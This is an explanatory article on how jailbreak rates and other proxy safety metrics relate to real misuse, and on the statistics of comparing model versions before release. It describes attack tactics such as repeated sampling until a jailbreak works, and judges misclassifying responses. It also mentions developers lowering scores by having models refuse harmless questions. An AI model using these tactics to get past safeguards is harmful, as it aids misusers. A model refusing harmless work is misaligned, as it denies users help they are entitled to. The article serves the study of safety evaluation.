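# How large a gain in proxy safety metrics must be to justify releasing an AI model

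## Safety proxies, real misuse and the release decision

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, in part to find out how easily people could use them to cause harm. They add safeguards to stop users from getting harmful help. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns) and account bans for people who keep trying to get harmful help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines jailbreaking as submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make a system produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. To find jailbreaks before attackers do, developers use a red team, a group of people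 or programs that act as attackers.

The red team's results are often summarized as a single number, the jailbreak rate, which research papers usually call the attack success rate. It is the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, under a stated set of attacks and a stated scoring rule. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers now routinely use such rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, or that a new protection has made a system safer.

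Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to jailbreak the current version of a model and succeeds in 100. It makes the same 1,000 attempts against a new version, scores them by the same rule, and succeeds in 50. The jailbreak rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, and the developer wants to release the new version because of that drop. Is the drop large enough to justify the release?

### Why developers measure a proxy

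The developer has measured the jailbreak rate, which is how often a red team gets past the model's safeguards, but the release decision depends on whether people will do less harm with the model's help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models go wrong, uses the term proxy for a measure like the jailbreak rate, an observed score used to infer something about a broader target. The target here is the misuse outcome, meaning harm that people cause in the world with the model's help, or the closest measurable event to it. *EvalSafetyGap* uses the term proxy–target divergence for cases where the proxy improves while an independent measurement of the target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. The developer can't detect divergence because it has measured only the proxy.

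The jailbreak rate is also only one of several proxies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests.

Measuring the harm itself would be better, but serious misuse is rare. If misusers of the old version caused one grave incident every two years and the new safeguards halved that rate, ten years of counting would find about five incidents under the old version and two or three under the new. Chance could easily produce that difference, and by then the developer would have replaced both versions many times. Misuse also takes time to show, because someone who gets help with a weapon today may need months to act on it. Misusers also hide what they do, so investigators may never connect an attack with a conversation.

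Misuse does happen. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites cases in which lone actors used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in combat and day-to-day operations, and states used them in cyberattacks. These cases don't show how common misuse is. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, fraud and other crimes with AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. They also find that the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how much current risk management reduces risk.

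A further objection to waiting for data on the gravest harms is that people would have to be killed or injured to produce it. If the model's weights, the files that anyone needs to run it, have been published, the developer cannot recall the model after learning of the harm. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the evidence dilemma: early action may entrench measures that do not work, and delay may leave society exposed. Developers therefore use what they can measure beforehand. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

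### What "large enough" involves

It seems possible to judge a fall from 10% to 5% in a proxy metric against a standard, such as a rule that any halving is enough to justify release. Such a rule would have to settle several different questions at once.

One question is whether the change is real. The red team's 50 fewer successes describe only the attempts it made. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the limits of such a result with an invented clinical trial, in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. The claim that the treatment would do as well among other patients is an inference, and it needs at least a test of statistical significance, which estimates how easily chance alone could have produced the difference. The claim that the treatment is *superior* is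 an evaluation, which depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and perhaps cost. "The new version is safer" is also an evaluation, so a significance test alone cannot establish it.

A better red-team score does not establish that a change lowers harm, because the scorer looks at what the model wrote and nobody in the test builds or attacks anything. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of three small models with public weights, notes that its own scores compare responses with a criterion and do not measure whether a response could facilitate harm. Even a low score therefore does not guarantee safety, and the scores are not evidence that harm has occurred.

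Even if harm falls, safeguards may not stop all misusers equally. They may stop a curious amateur who gives up after two refusals but delay a well-funded group by only an afternoon. Some of the people the new version refuses will also go elsewhere. FAR.AI's testers found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and between kinds of risk, and they point out that a terrorist refused by one model could try others.

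Even if better proxy scores do reduce real misuse, the size of the reduction is uncertain. Fifty fewer successful attacks in the laboratory might correspond to half as much harm outside it, a tenth less, or almost no change. Once the remaining harm has been estimated, someone must still decide whether it is acceptable. That decision depends partly on values, so red-teaming alone cannot settle it.

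A developer can have strong evidence on some of these questions and none on others. The easiest to answer is whether the change is real, because more testing helps. But a statistically significant change is not necessarily an important one, since significance depends partly on the amount of testing, while practical importance depends on how the change affects harm. Suppose the red team had made 200,000 independent attempts against each version and the success rate had fallen from 10% to 9.8%. The usual test at the 5% level would count the difference as significant, but hardly anyone would think it a reason to release a model. A fall from ten successes in 100 attempts to five could easily be luck, though if it were real it might matter a good deal.

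### Relative gains and absolute risk

There are two ways of stating the developer's gain. The absolute reduction is 10% − 5% = 5 percentage points. The relative reduction divides this by the starting rate:

(10% − 5%) / 10% = 50%.

"We halved the jailbreak rate" is a relative claim that could describe a fall from 40% to 20% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, so readers cannot tell from it how high the rate still is.

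The level of risk depends on how many attempts misusers make as well as on the jailbreak rate. Suppose they make 1,000 serious attempts a year against the old version and succeed at the red team's rate of 10%, so that 100 get through. If they make as many attempts against the new version, with its 5% rate, 50 will get through. But a new version may well attract more users, including malicious ones. With 3,000 attempts a year, 150 would get through, 50% more than before, even though the developer could correctly claim to have halved the jailbreak rate.

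The new version may also be more capable, which would make each successful jailbreak more useful to the person who achieves it. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The jailbreak rate reflects only part of the probability and does not measure severity. If attempts stayed at 1,000 and each success led on average to twice the harm, halving the jailbreak rate would leave expected harm unchanged.

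A low failure rate can still produce many harmful outputs when a model is widely used. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, resisted 89% of attempts in the family of attacks that worked best against it. The study argues that with millions of interactions a day, the remaining 11% amounts to a steady stream of harmful outputs. The number of harmful outputs also depends on what share of interactions are attacks, because the 11% applies only to those. Even if only one in 10,000 of ten million daily interactions were an attack of this kind, about 110 of the 1,000 attacks would succeed each day. The study also found that robustness improved in some cases and declined in others between versions, and that the changes varied by kind of harm, so a developer cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

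Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on a risk threshold, the level of expected harm above which a release is unacceptable. The size of the gain can then be almost irrelevant. If the old version was far above the threshold, the new one may be too, even with half the jailbreak rate. A developer whose old version was far below the threshold might reasonably release a new one with a slightly higher rate. The threshold is often hard to identify because companies, according to Bengio and colleagues, often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policies and practices. Some state it in terms of marginal risk, the extent to which a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The baseline could then be the old version's 10% jailbreak rate or a rival's model that misusers can already reach. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who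 gets access, since releasing a model to a few vetted customers exposes it to fewer misusers than releasing it to the public.

### The medical precedent

Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty, and they have the most developed methods for deciding when a proxy is good enough. They call the proxy a surrogate endpoint, which *SurroPilot* (2026) defines as a laboratory measurement, physical sign or similar marker meant to predict clinical benefit without measuring it directly. The standard example is blood pressure, used as a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering a raised blood pressure does a patient no immediate good, but trials have amply shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that it lowers blood pressure. *Reporting of surrogate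 endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* reproduces a passage citing a pooled analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which the relative reduction in strokes was proportional to the fall in systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings. Statisticians also have formal tests of whether a surrogate is valid. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, calculated the surrogate threshold effect for blood pressure, which is the smallest fall from which one can predict any benefit. Other surrogates are less reliable. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a treatment may improve the surrogate and harm the patient, and that a surrogate may perform differently in a new population. For this reason,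 when the US Food and Drug Administration grants a drug accelerated approval based on a surrogate, it requires later trials to confirm the benefit.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the testing of language-model systems in general. A developer who argues that a lower jailbreak rate means less harm from misuse is like a drug company that can show its drug lowers blood pressure but doesn't have the 123 trials linking lower blood pressure to better health.

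### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined how published safety tests relate scores to harm. They reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing models. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints and of papers from the main conferences and libraries in machine learning, language processing and AI fairness for "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper was in English and introduced a safety benchmark. They classified the benchmarks in batches, found no new patterns after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure.

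Stopping at that point is a sensible way to discover what kinds of practice exist, but a weaker basis for estimating percentages, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. The sample also covers far more than jailbreaks and consists of published benchmarks, so developers' private tests may look different.

With that allowance, 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) evaluated only predefined, known risks, for example by trying a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipated, and only seven went beyond that. If the red team in the 10%-to-5% case worked from a fixed list of prompts, the developer may have halved the rate by blocking those prompts, but attackers can use others.

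The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the grades they used. Pass/fail scoring treats an insulting joke and a usable weapon recipe as one failure each. A new version that blocked the 50 mildest of the old version's 100 failures but let the 50 worst through would still achieve the developer's 5%, while leaving nearly all the danger in place.

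Yu and colleagues illustrate the general point with a toxicity score, which measures how offensive a model's output is. If the score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because the scale is typically unvalidated and its relation to real-world outcomes is unknown. They do not, however, present a case in which a score halved and measured harm did not change.

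Similar refusal rates can correspond to very different amounts of harmful output. In one set of test results, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 82.6% of prompts for sexual content and 84.7% of prompts about violence and extremism. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests occur in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries (5.93% for sexual content and 0.79% for violence and extremism). They estimated that harmful answers would occur in about 1.03% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism, a more than eightfold difference. WildChat is not a representative sample of AI use, so these figures support only a rough estimate of the gap.

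In this calculation, halving the failure rate halves the number of harmful answers within a category, provided that people keep asking at the same rate. The harm from those answers need not change in proportion. Yu and colleagues argue that twice as many failures on extremism prompts may do far more than twice the damage, because some risks spread through society nonlinearly. By the same reasoning, half as many failures might remove much more than half of the damage, or hardly any of it if the answers that still get through are the ones a capable attacker needed.

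## What a jailbreak rate measures and when two rates can be compared

The developer who cut the jailbreak rate from 10% to 5% made the same number of attempts against both versions and scored them by the same rule. Published comparisons are often less careful, and even this one leaves questions unanswered. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on the model, how testers attack it, the kind of attacker they assume, how they score responses and how they sample. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

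A jailbreak rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. In the published description of Claude 2, a model from 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur notes, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them could be as little as a fifth of the published one.

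### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an observed jailbreak rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack of a certain kind succeeds against a certain system. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make, what information and resources they have, and how many tries they get. Two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each observed rate measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

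Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods against Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. The new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the older one on 31%, and the researchers concluded that the new method was more effective. But they had generated only one response per request for the older method. For the new method they generated 392, used a scoring program to pick the most promising, and counted the request as a success if that response passed. Suppose a request has only a 1% chance of succeeding on any one try. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

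1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 = 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

A request that fails 99 times in 100 on a single try will almost always succeed at least once in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but the gap between 31% and 89% can't show it, because nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the extra 391 tries. A fairer test would have given the older method 392 tries as well.

Repeating a request can greatly raise the jailbreak rate by itself. In an earlier study by another group, 31% of 160 undisguised harmful requests succeeded on one try against the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues put each request to the model 50 times, counted it as successful if any try worked, and got 83%. The best of the 17 attack methods in the earlier study had reached 88%. The two studies used different scoring programs, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that much of an elaborate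 attack's apparent success may come from repeated tries.

The number of tries per request can change which version of a model looks safer to release. Suppose that 10% of harmful requests always succeed against the old version and the other 90% never do. Its jailbreak rate is 10% whether the red team tries each request once or 50 times. Suppose also that every request has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try against the new version. The one-try rate has halved, but an attacker who tries each request 50 times succeeds with 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of them. This example is extreme, but Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder form of the effect. As they varied a model's settings, its one-try rate mostly stayed near 20% while its 49-try rate rose, because many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working.

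The choice of attacks can also favour one version. If the red team refined its attacks against the old version, some may fail on the new one only because nobody has adapted them to it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe a robustness test from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The test's rules exclude any model used to create or tune the attacks, but one was included by mistake, and the researchers warn that its measured weakness may be exaggerated. Similarly, the old version's 10% may be too high relative to the new version's 5%, unless the red team had as much time to work on the new one.

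Another problem is that some of the requests may not be harmful. The 160 requests in the earlier study included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in its political activities category and found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly fine. Yet the earlier study reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models. A developer could lower its score on such a test without making anyone safer, by making the model refuse harmless questions.

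### What the scorer counts as success

After the model responds, a person or program must decide whether the attack succeeded. Maple and colleagues found no standard definition of success. Some researchers count any response that is not an explicit refusal, others require a substantive attempt to answer, and others require that the response fulfil the harmful request. Maple and colleagues give this disagreement as one reason they sometimes could not reproduce other researchers' published success rates. Most large tests leave the decision to a judge, which here means a program, usually another language model, that labels each response.

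Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, checked a judge's decisions by hand. An automated system made 225 attacks on each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, asking for explosives instructions, a phishing email or help breaking into a computer. The judge scored 60.9% of the attacks on GPT-4o and 40.0% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One of the researchers then read every response scored as a success and counted only those that gave specific, usable means of causing harm. The rate fell to 45.8% for GPT-4o and 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The responses that the judge had counted against Claude Sonnet 4 were refusals, harmless reinterpretations of the request, or educational material with caveats.

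As the attacking system learned from its successes over 15 rounds, its judged success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 6.7% to 46.7%, but the manual check found no usable harmful content from any round. A developer who saw the rate fall from 46.7% to 6.7% would think it had made a large safety gain, even though the manual check had found no usable harmful content at either rate.

The exact zero deserves less confidence than the general pattern. One person read each flagged response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. That person did not read the responses the judge had left unflagged, so the check could find false alarms but not harmful responses that the judge had missed. The models also had different judges, with GPT-4o scoring Claude Sonnet 4 and a Claude model scoring GPT-4o. Riegler and colleagues therefore rescored the responses with a published rubric that gives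 partial credit for partial compliance. Two automated graders scored every response and put GPT-4o at 42.7% and 44.0%, close to the manual figure, and Claude Sonnet 4 at 11.6% and 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate evidently depends a lot on what counts as harmful, but under every definition used, the gap between the models is wider than in the original scoring. Newer models have since replaced both, so the size of the correction may be different today.

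### The jailbreak tax

A response can look like usable instructions and still be wrong. Checking a bomb design takes expertise, and testers rarely know how good a design the model would have produced without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by using questions with known answers. They took mathematics problems, from school to competition level, and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and instructed or trained models to refuse them as though they were dangerous. They also reworded school problems to mention topics such as bombs or drug trafficking, to trigger a commercial model's own safeguards. Because strange wording might cause mistakes, they made a parallel, harmless version about things like unicorns and potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

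They then ran eight attacks across five such sets of questions. For each attack they recorded how often the model gave an answer instead of refusing, and what share of those answers were correct. They compared that share with the accuracy of the same model before they had made it refuse:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under the most damaging attack it lost 91% of that accuracy, so only about 8% of the answers it gave were right. The largest loss in any experiment was 92%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, which means that the losses came from the attacks and not from the refusal training. On the reworded problems, some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to answer more than 99% of the time, with accuracy losses of up to 26%.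 Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. They also found that the losses were no smaller for larger models and not consistently greater on harder problems.

For an attacker who wants correct answers, the relevant measure is the success rate multiplied by the accuracy of the answers. Suppose that 50 of the old version's 100 successful jailbreaks used a method with a 90% tax and the other 50 used a method with no tax, and that the model without safeguards would have answered every question correctly. The attackers got 5 + 50 = 55 correct answers. If the new version blocks only one of the methods, the jailbreak rate falls by half whichever method it blocks, but the number of correct answers falls to 50 if it blocks the method with the 90% tax and to 5 if it blocks the method with no tax.

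Counting every bypass as equally harmful can overstate the level of risk and make a gain look larger or smaller than it is. The percentages probably don't carry over to real misuse, because a maths answer is either right or wrong, whereas flawed instructions may still help someone who can spot the mistake. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safeguards to measure the tax on harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

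### How a judge can reverse a gain

Judges make mistakes in both directions. Write α for the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) for the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR (false positive rate) for the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. The rate that testers should expect to see is then

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two jailbreak rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each system, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the system with the lower rate, and 90% and 30% on the other.

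A change in the judge's false-alarm rate could produce the developer's whole gain. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against both versions and the judge catches every success. If it also wrongly flags 5.3% of the failed attacks on the old version and none on the new, the measured rates will be about 10% and 5%. When real successes are rare, the judge could wrongly flag nearly all the responses, so a small change in its false-alarm rate can look like a large change in safety.

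A judge can also hide a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, which deals with product quality and not with misuse, works through a case in which the share of good responses rises from 63% to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it passes 90% of good responses, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning that it fails 95% of bad ones and wrongly passes the other 5%. For the old version it reports

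0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%.

If it were equally accurate on the new version, it would report

0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%.

The measured gain would be 1.70 points instead of 2.0, which is too small but in the right direction. Now suppose that the judge is three points less sensitive to good responses from the new version, perhaps because they are phrased in an unfamiliar way. It reports

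0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%.

The measurement shows a loss of 0.25 points when the true change is a gain of 2.0 points. More testing reduces the random error but does not correct this bias.

The algebra is the same if "good" means "safe", and there is evidence that judges do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two kinds of judge often took for harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A new version that declines requests in a new style could cause the same trouble. The remedy is for people to label a sample of responses from both versions and estimate the judge's errors separately for each. The developer can then recover the true rate by reversing the formula:

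α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the product-quality example, where a "positive" is a good response, the correction for the new version gives (0.583 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05) = 0.65, the true figure. The correction is only as accurate as the labels, and people also disagree about borderline responses.

### Measuring the damage that attacks do

Testers can also compare one model with and without attacks, rather than two versions under attack. The MLCommons benchmark does this with its Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests minus the share when attacks disguise the same requests. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with public weights on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm, and reported results for 11 attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points.

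The gap between a model's unsafe response rates with and without attacks separates the attacks' effect from the model's usual behavior. But a model that already answers many plain harmful requests has less room to get worse. If one model goes from 2% unsafe responses to 20% under attack, and another goes from 30% to 35%, the second has a smaller gap (5 points against 18) but gives unsafe responses more often in both conditions.

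In the benchmark, models under attack gave unsafe responses to 16.67% of requests about violent crimes and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. Without attacks, the figures were 1.56% and 20.31%. The Resilience Gap is therefore 15.11 points for violent crimes and −2.64 for sexual content. Judged by the gap alone, safeguards against violent crime look much weaker than those against sexual content, although they work far better without attacks and about equally well under attack. A developer could also shrink its gap by releasing a version that answers more harmful requests without attacks, so the gap is informative only alongside the two rates.

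Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models may have detected the attacks and refused, or failed to interpret the disguised requests. The judge may also have misclassified the responses. Maple and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They caution against comparing the gap of 7.57 with the 19.8 points from an earlier release of the benchmark, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

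The judge is a serious weakness. On a set of human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates on the benchmark, the measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9%, even for a model that was always safe. The measured rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge's error rates on the benchmark must have been different, which makes it hard to know how much of the 7.57-point gap between them is real. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for comparing models, but they accept that its errors may vary between models and between attacked and plain requests, in which case the errors would not cancel out.

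### Test prompts and real use

Even after a developer matches the attacks and the number of tries and corrects for the judge's errors, its two rates describe only the requests in the test, which may not resemble the requests people make after release. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 when measured by shared words and 0.19 when measured by numerical representations of meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high. The two sets of test prompts also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so they don't represent the same population of requests.

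This shows that the test prompts do not represent ordinary use, which is unsurprising because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. As Kaur says, the prompts could still be close to what real attackers send, which is what their designers intended. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to whether a safeguard that stops one request will stop another.

To estimate the jailbreak rate among misusers from the red team's 5%, the developer would need to know how misusers' requests differ from the red team's. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would allow this comparison, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing tests.

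## How much testing is needed to show a gain

The developer's counts, 100 successes in 1,000 attempts and then 50, are evidence about both whether the new version is safer than the old one and how high the new version's failure rate could still be. A test large enough to answer one question may be far too small to answer the other.

In a single-author preprint, Kaur calculates how much testing each question takes, using assumed rather than measured harm rates (the share of test prompts that draw a harmful response). The formulas are standard, and recalculating the sample sizes below gives the same figures. Whether those sample sizes apply to a particular model depends on its real harm rate.

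### Comparing two versions

A one-sided significance test at the 5% level reports a gain only if the new version does so much better that luck alone would produce such a gap at most 5% of the time. The power of the test is the chance that it reports a gain of a given size when the gain is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, and each version gets its own set of n independent prompts, the test needs

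n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power, and the square brackets contain the random variation in the two scores. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%,

n = 6.183 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679 prompts per version.

For the developer's fall from 10% to 5%,

n = 6.183 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.05² ≈ 341 prompts per version, rounding up.

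Both changes halve the failure rate, but showing the gain takes almost eleven times as much testing when failures are rarer, because testers need to see enough failures to compare the two versions. With 341 prompts, they should expect about 34 failures from the old version and 17 from the new one. At the lower rates, they need 3,679 prompts to see about as many.

The developer's 1,000 attempts per version are therefore more than enough to show that the rate fell, provided that the attempts are independent. The size of the fall is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 7.3 percentage points, and the relative reduction could be anything from about 31% to 64%, so the developer has not shown that the rate fell by half.

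At a harm rate of 1%, popular test sets are too small to detect a halving reliably. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench (520 prompts) detected one 22.6% of the time and HarmBench (400 prompts) 18.7%. None of the eight test sets reached 80%, although four did when the starting rate was 8%. Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 520 prompts, the observed gap usually has to be about 0.9 percentage points to count as significant, although the true gap is 0.5, so a developer who publicised only its significant gains would overstate them.

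Some measured rates are higher than 1%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that about 3.6% of the responses in its seven-model collection were harmful. Detecting a halving of that rate takes about 1,000 prompts per version.

Testers need fewer prompts if they give both versions the same ones. Chance variation in prompt difficulty then affects both scores alike and largely cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that this design cut the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15. Those tests measured accuracy, and the reduction depends on how often two models fail on the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 509 prompts drew a harmful response from at least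 one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. Another 43 drew one from all three models in Google's Gemma family and no others. Two versions of one model probably share more failures than unrelated models do, so the reduction may be substantial, but a developer would have to measure it.

Running each prompt several times and averaging the results also makes smaller gains detectable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and found that a single response disagreed with the majority on about 7.5% of prompts. In a hypothetical 198-question test in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. More answers per question would reduce it only slightly further, because most of the remaining uncertainty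 comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

A developer who tests many kinds of harm separately needs more prompts for each. With ten categories and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gain is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A common remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of categories. The developer would then need 643 prompts per version in each category to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, far more than the 24 per category in the MLCommons benchmark.

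### Clean results and upper bounds

For serious harms, developers often report that testers found no failures at all. If a model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts, it gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability

(1 − p)^n.

A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, so the model would pass the test more often than not.

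To turn a clean result into an upper bound, testers look for the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Zero failures in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. Testers can also calculate a bound when they find failures. The developer's 50 failures in 1,000 imply that the new version's failure rate is probably at most a little over 6%.

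Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%. Testers need 2,995 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model with a 0.1% failure rate. The largest prompt set that Kaur examined had 2,100.

These bounds assume that the judge detects every failure. The MLCommons judge misses 16.4% of them. If a judge with that miss rate flagged none of 520 responses, the bound would rise from 0.57% to about 0.69%, because it has to be divided by the share of failures the judge catches (0.836). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a formal test for certifying a model's failure rate when the judge makes such errors.

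### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound rules out high rates but does not say how strongly a clean result favours one plausible rate over another. For that, statisticians use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Suppose that a risky model has a harm rate of p₁ and an acceptable one has half that rate, p₂. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

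Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is 1, the result is no evidence either way, and if Λ is 0.1, the odds fall tenfold. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives a Λ of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should then lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

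To find how many prompts would bring the ratio down to a chosen level τ, set Λ equal to τ and solve for n:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)] ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₂).

How small τ should be depends on how harmful it would be to release a risky model compared with delaying a safe one. The table uses τ = 0.1 and an acceptable rate equal to half the rate in the first column. The last column comes from the earlier power formula.

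| Harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to hold that chance to 5% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | Prompts per version needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 | about 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 | about 371,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 | about 3.7 million |

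Some people have concluded from recent criticism of red-teaming that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur argues against this view, but the lower half of the table supports it. The harms that worry people most may be very rare in tests, and a clean run of 520 prompts provides almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000. If the prompts also differ from those of real attackers, even a large clean run may provide little evidence about misuse.

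Kaur replies that benchmarks support specific claims, which anyone can calculate before running the test. In the top row, 520 prompts with no harmful outputs are more than enough to cut the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of ten. Kaur is right about this, and "We found no harmful outputs" means little unless the developer also reports the number of prompts and the rate that this number can rule out. But the sceptics are also right about the harms in the bottom rows, which may be the ones that matter for a release decision.

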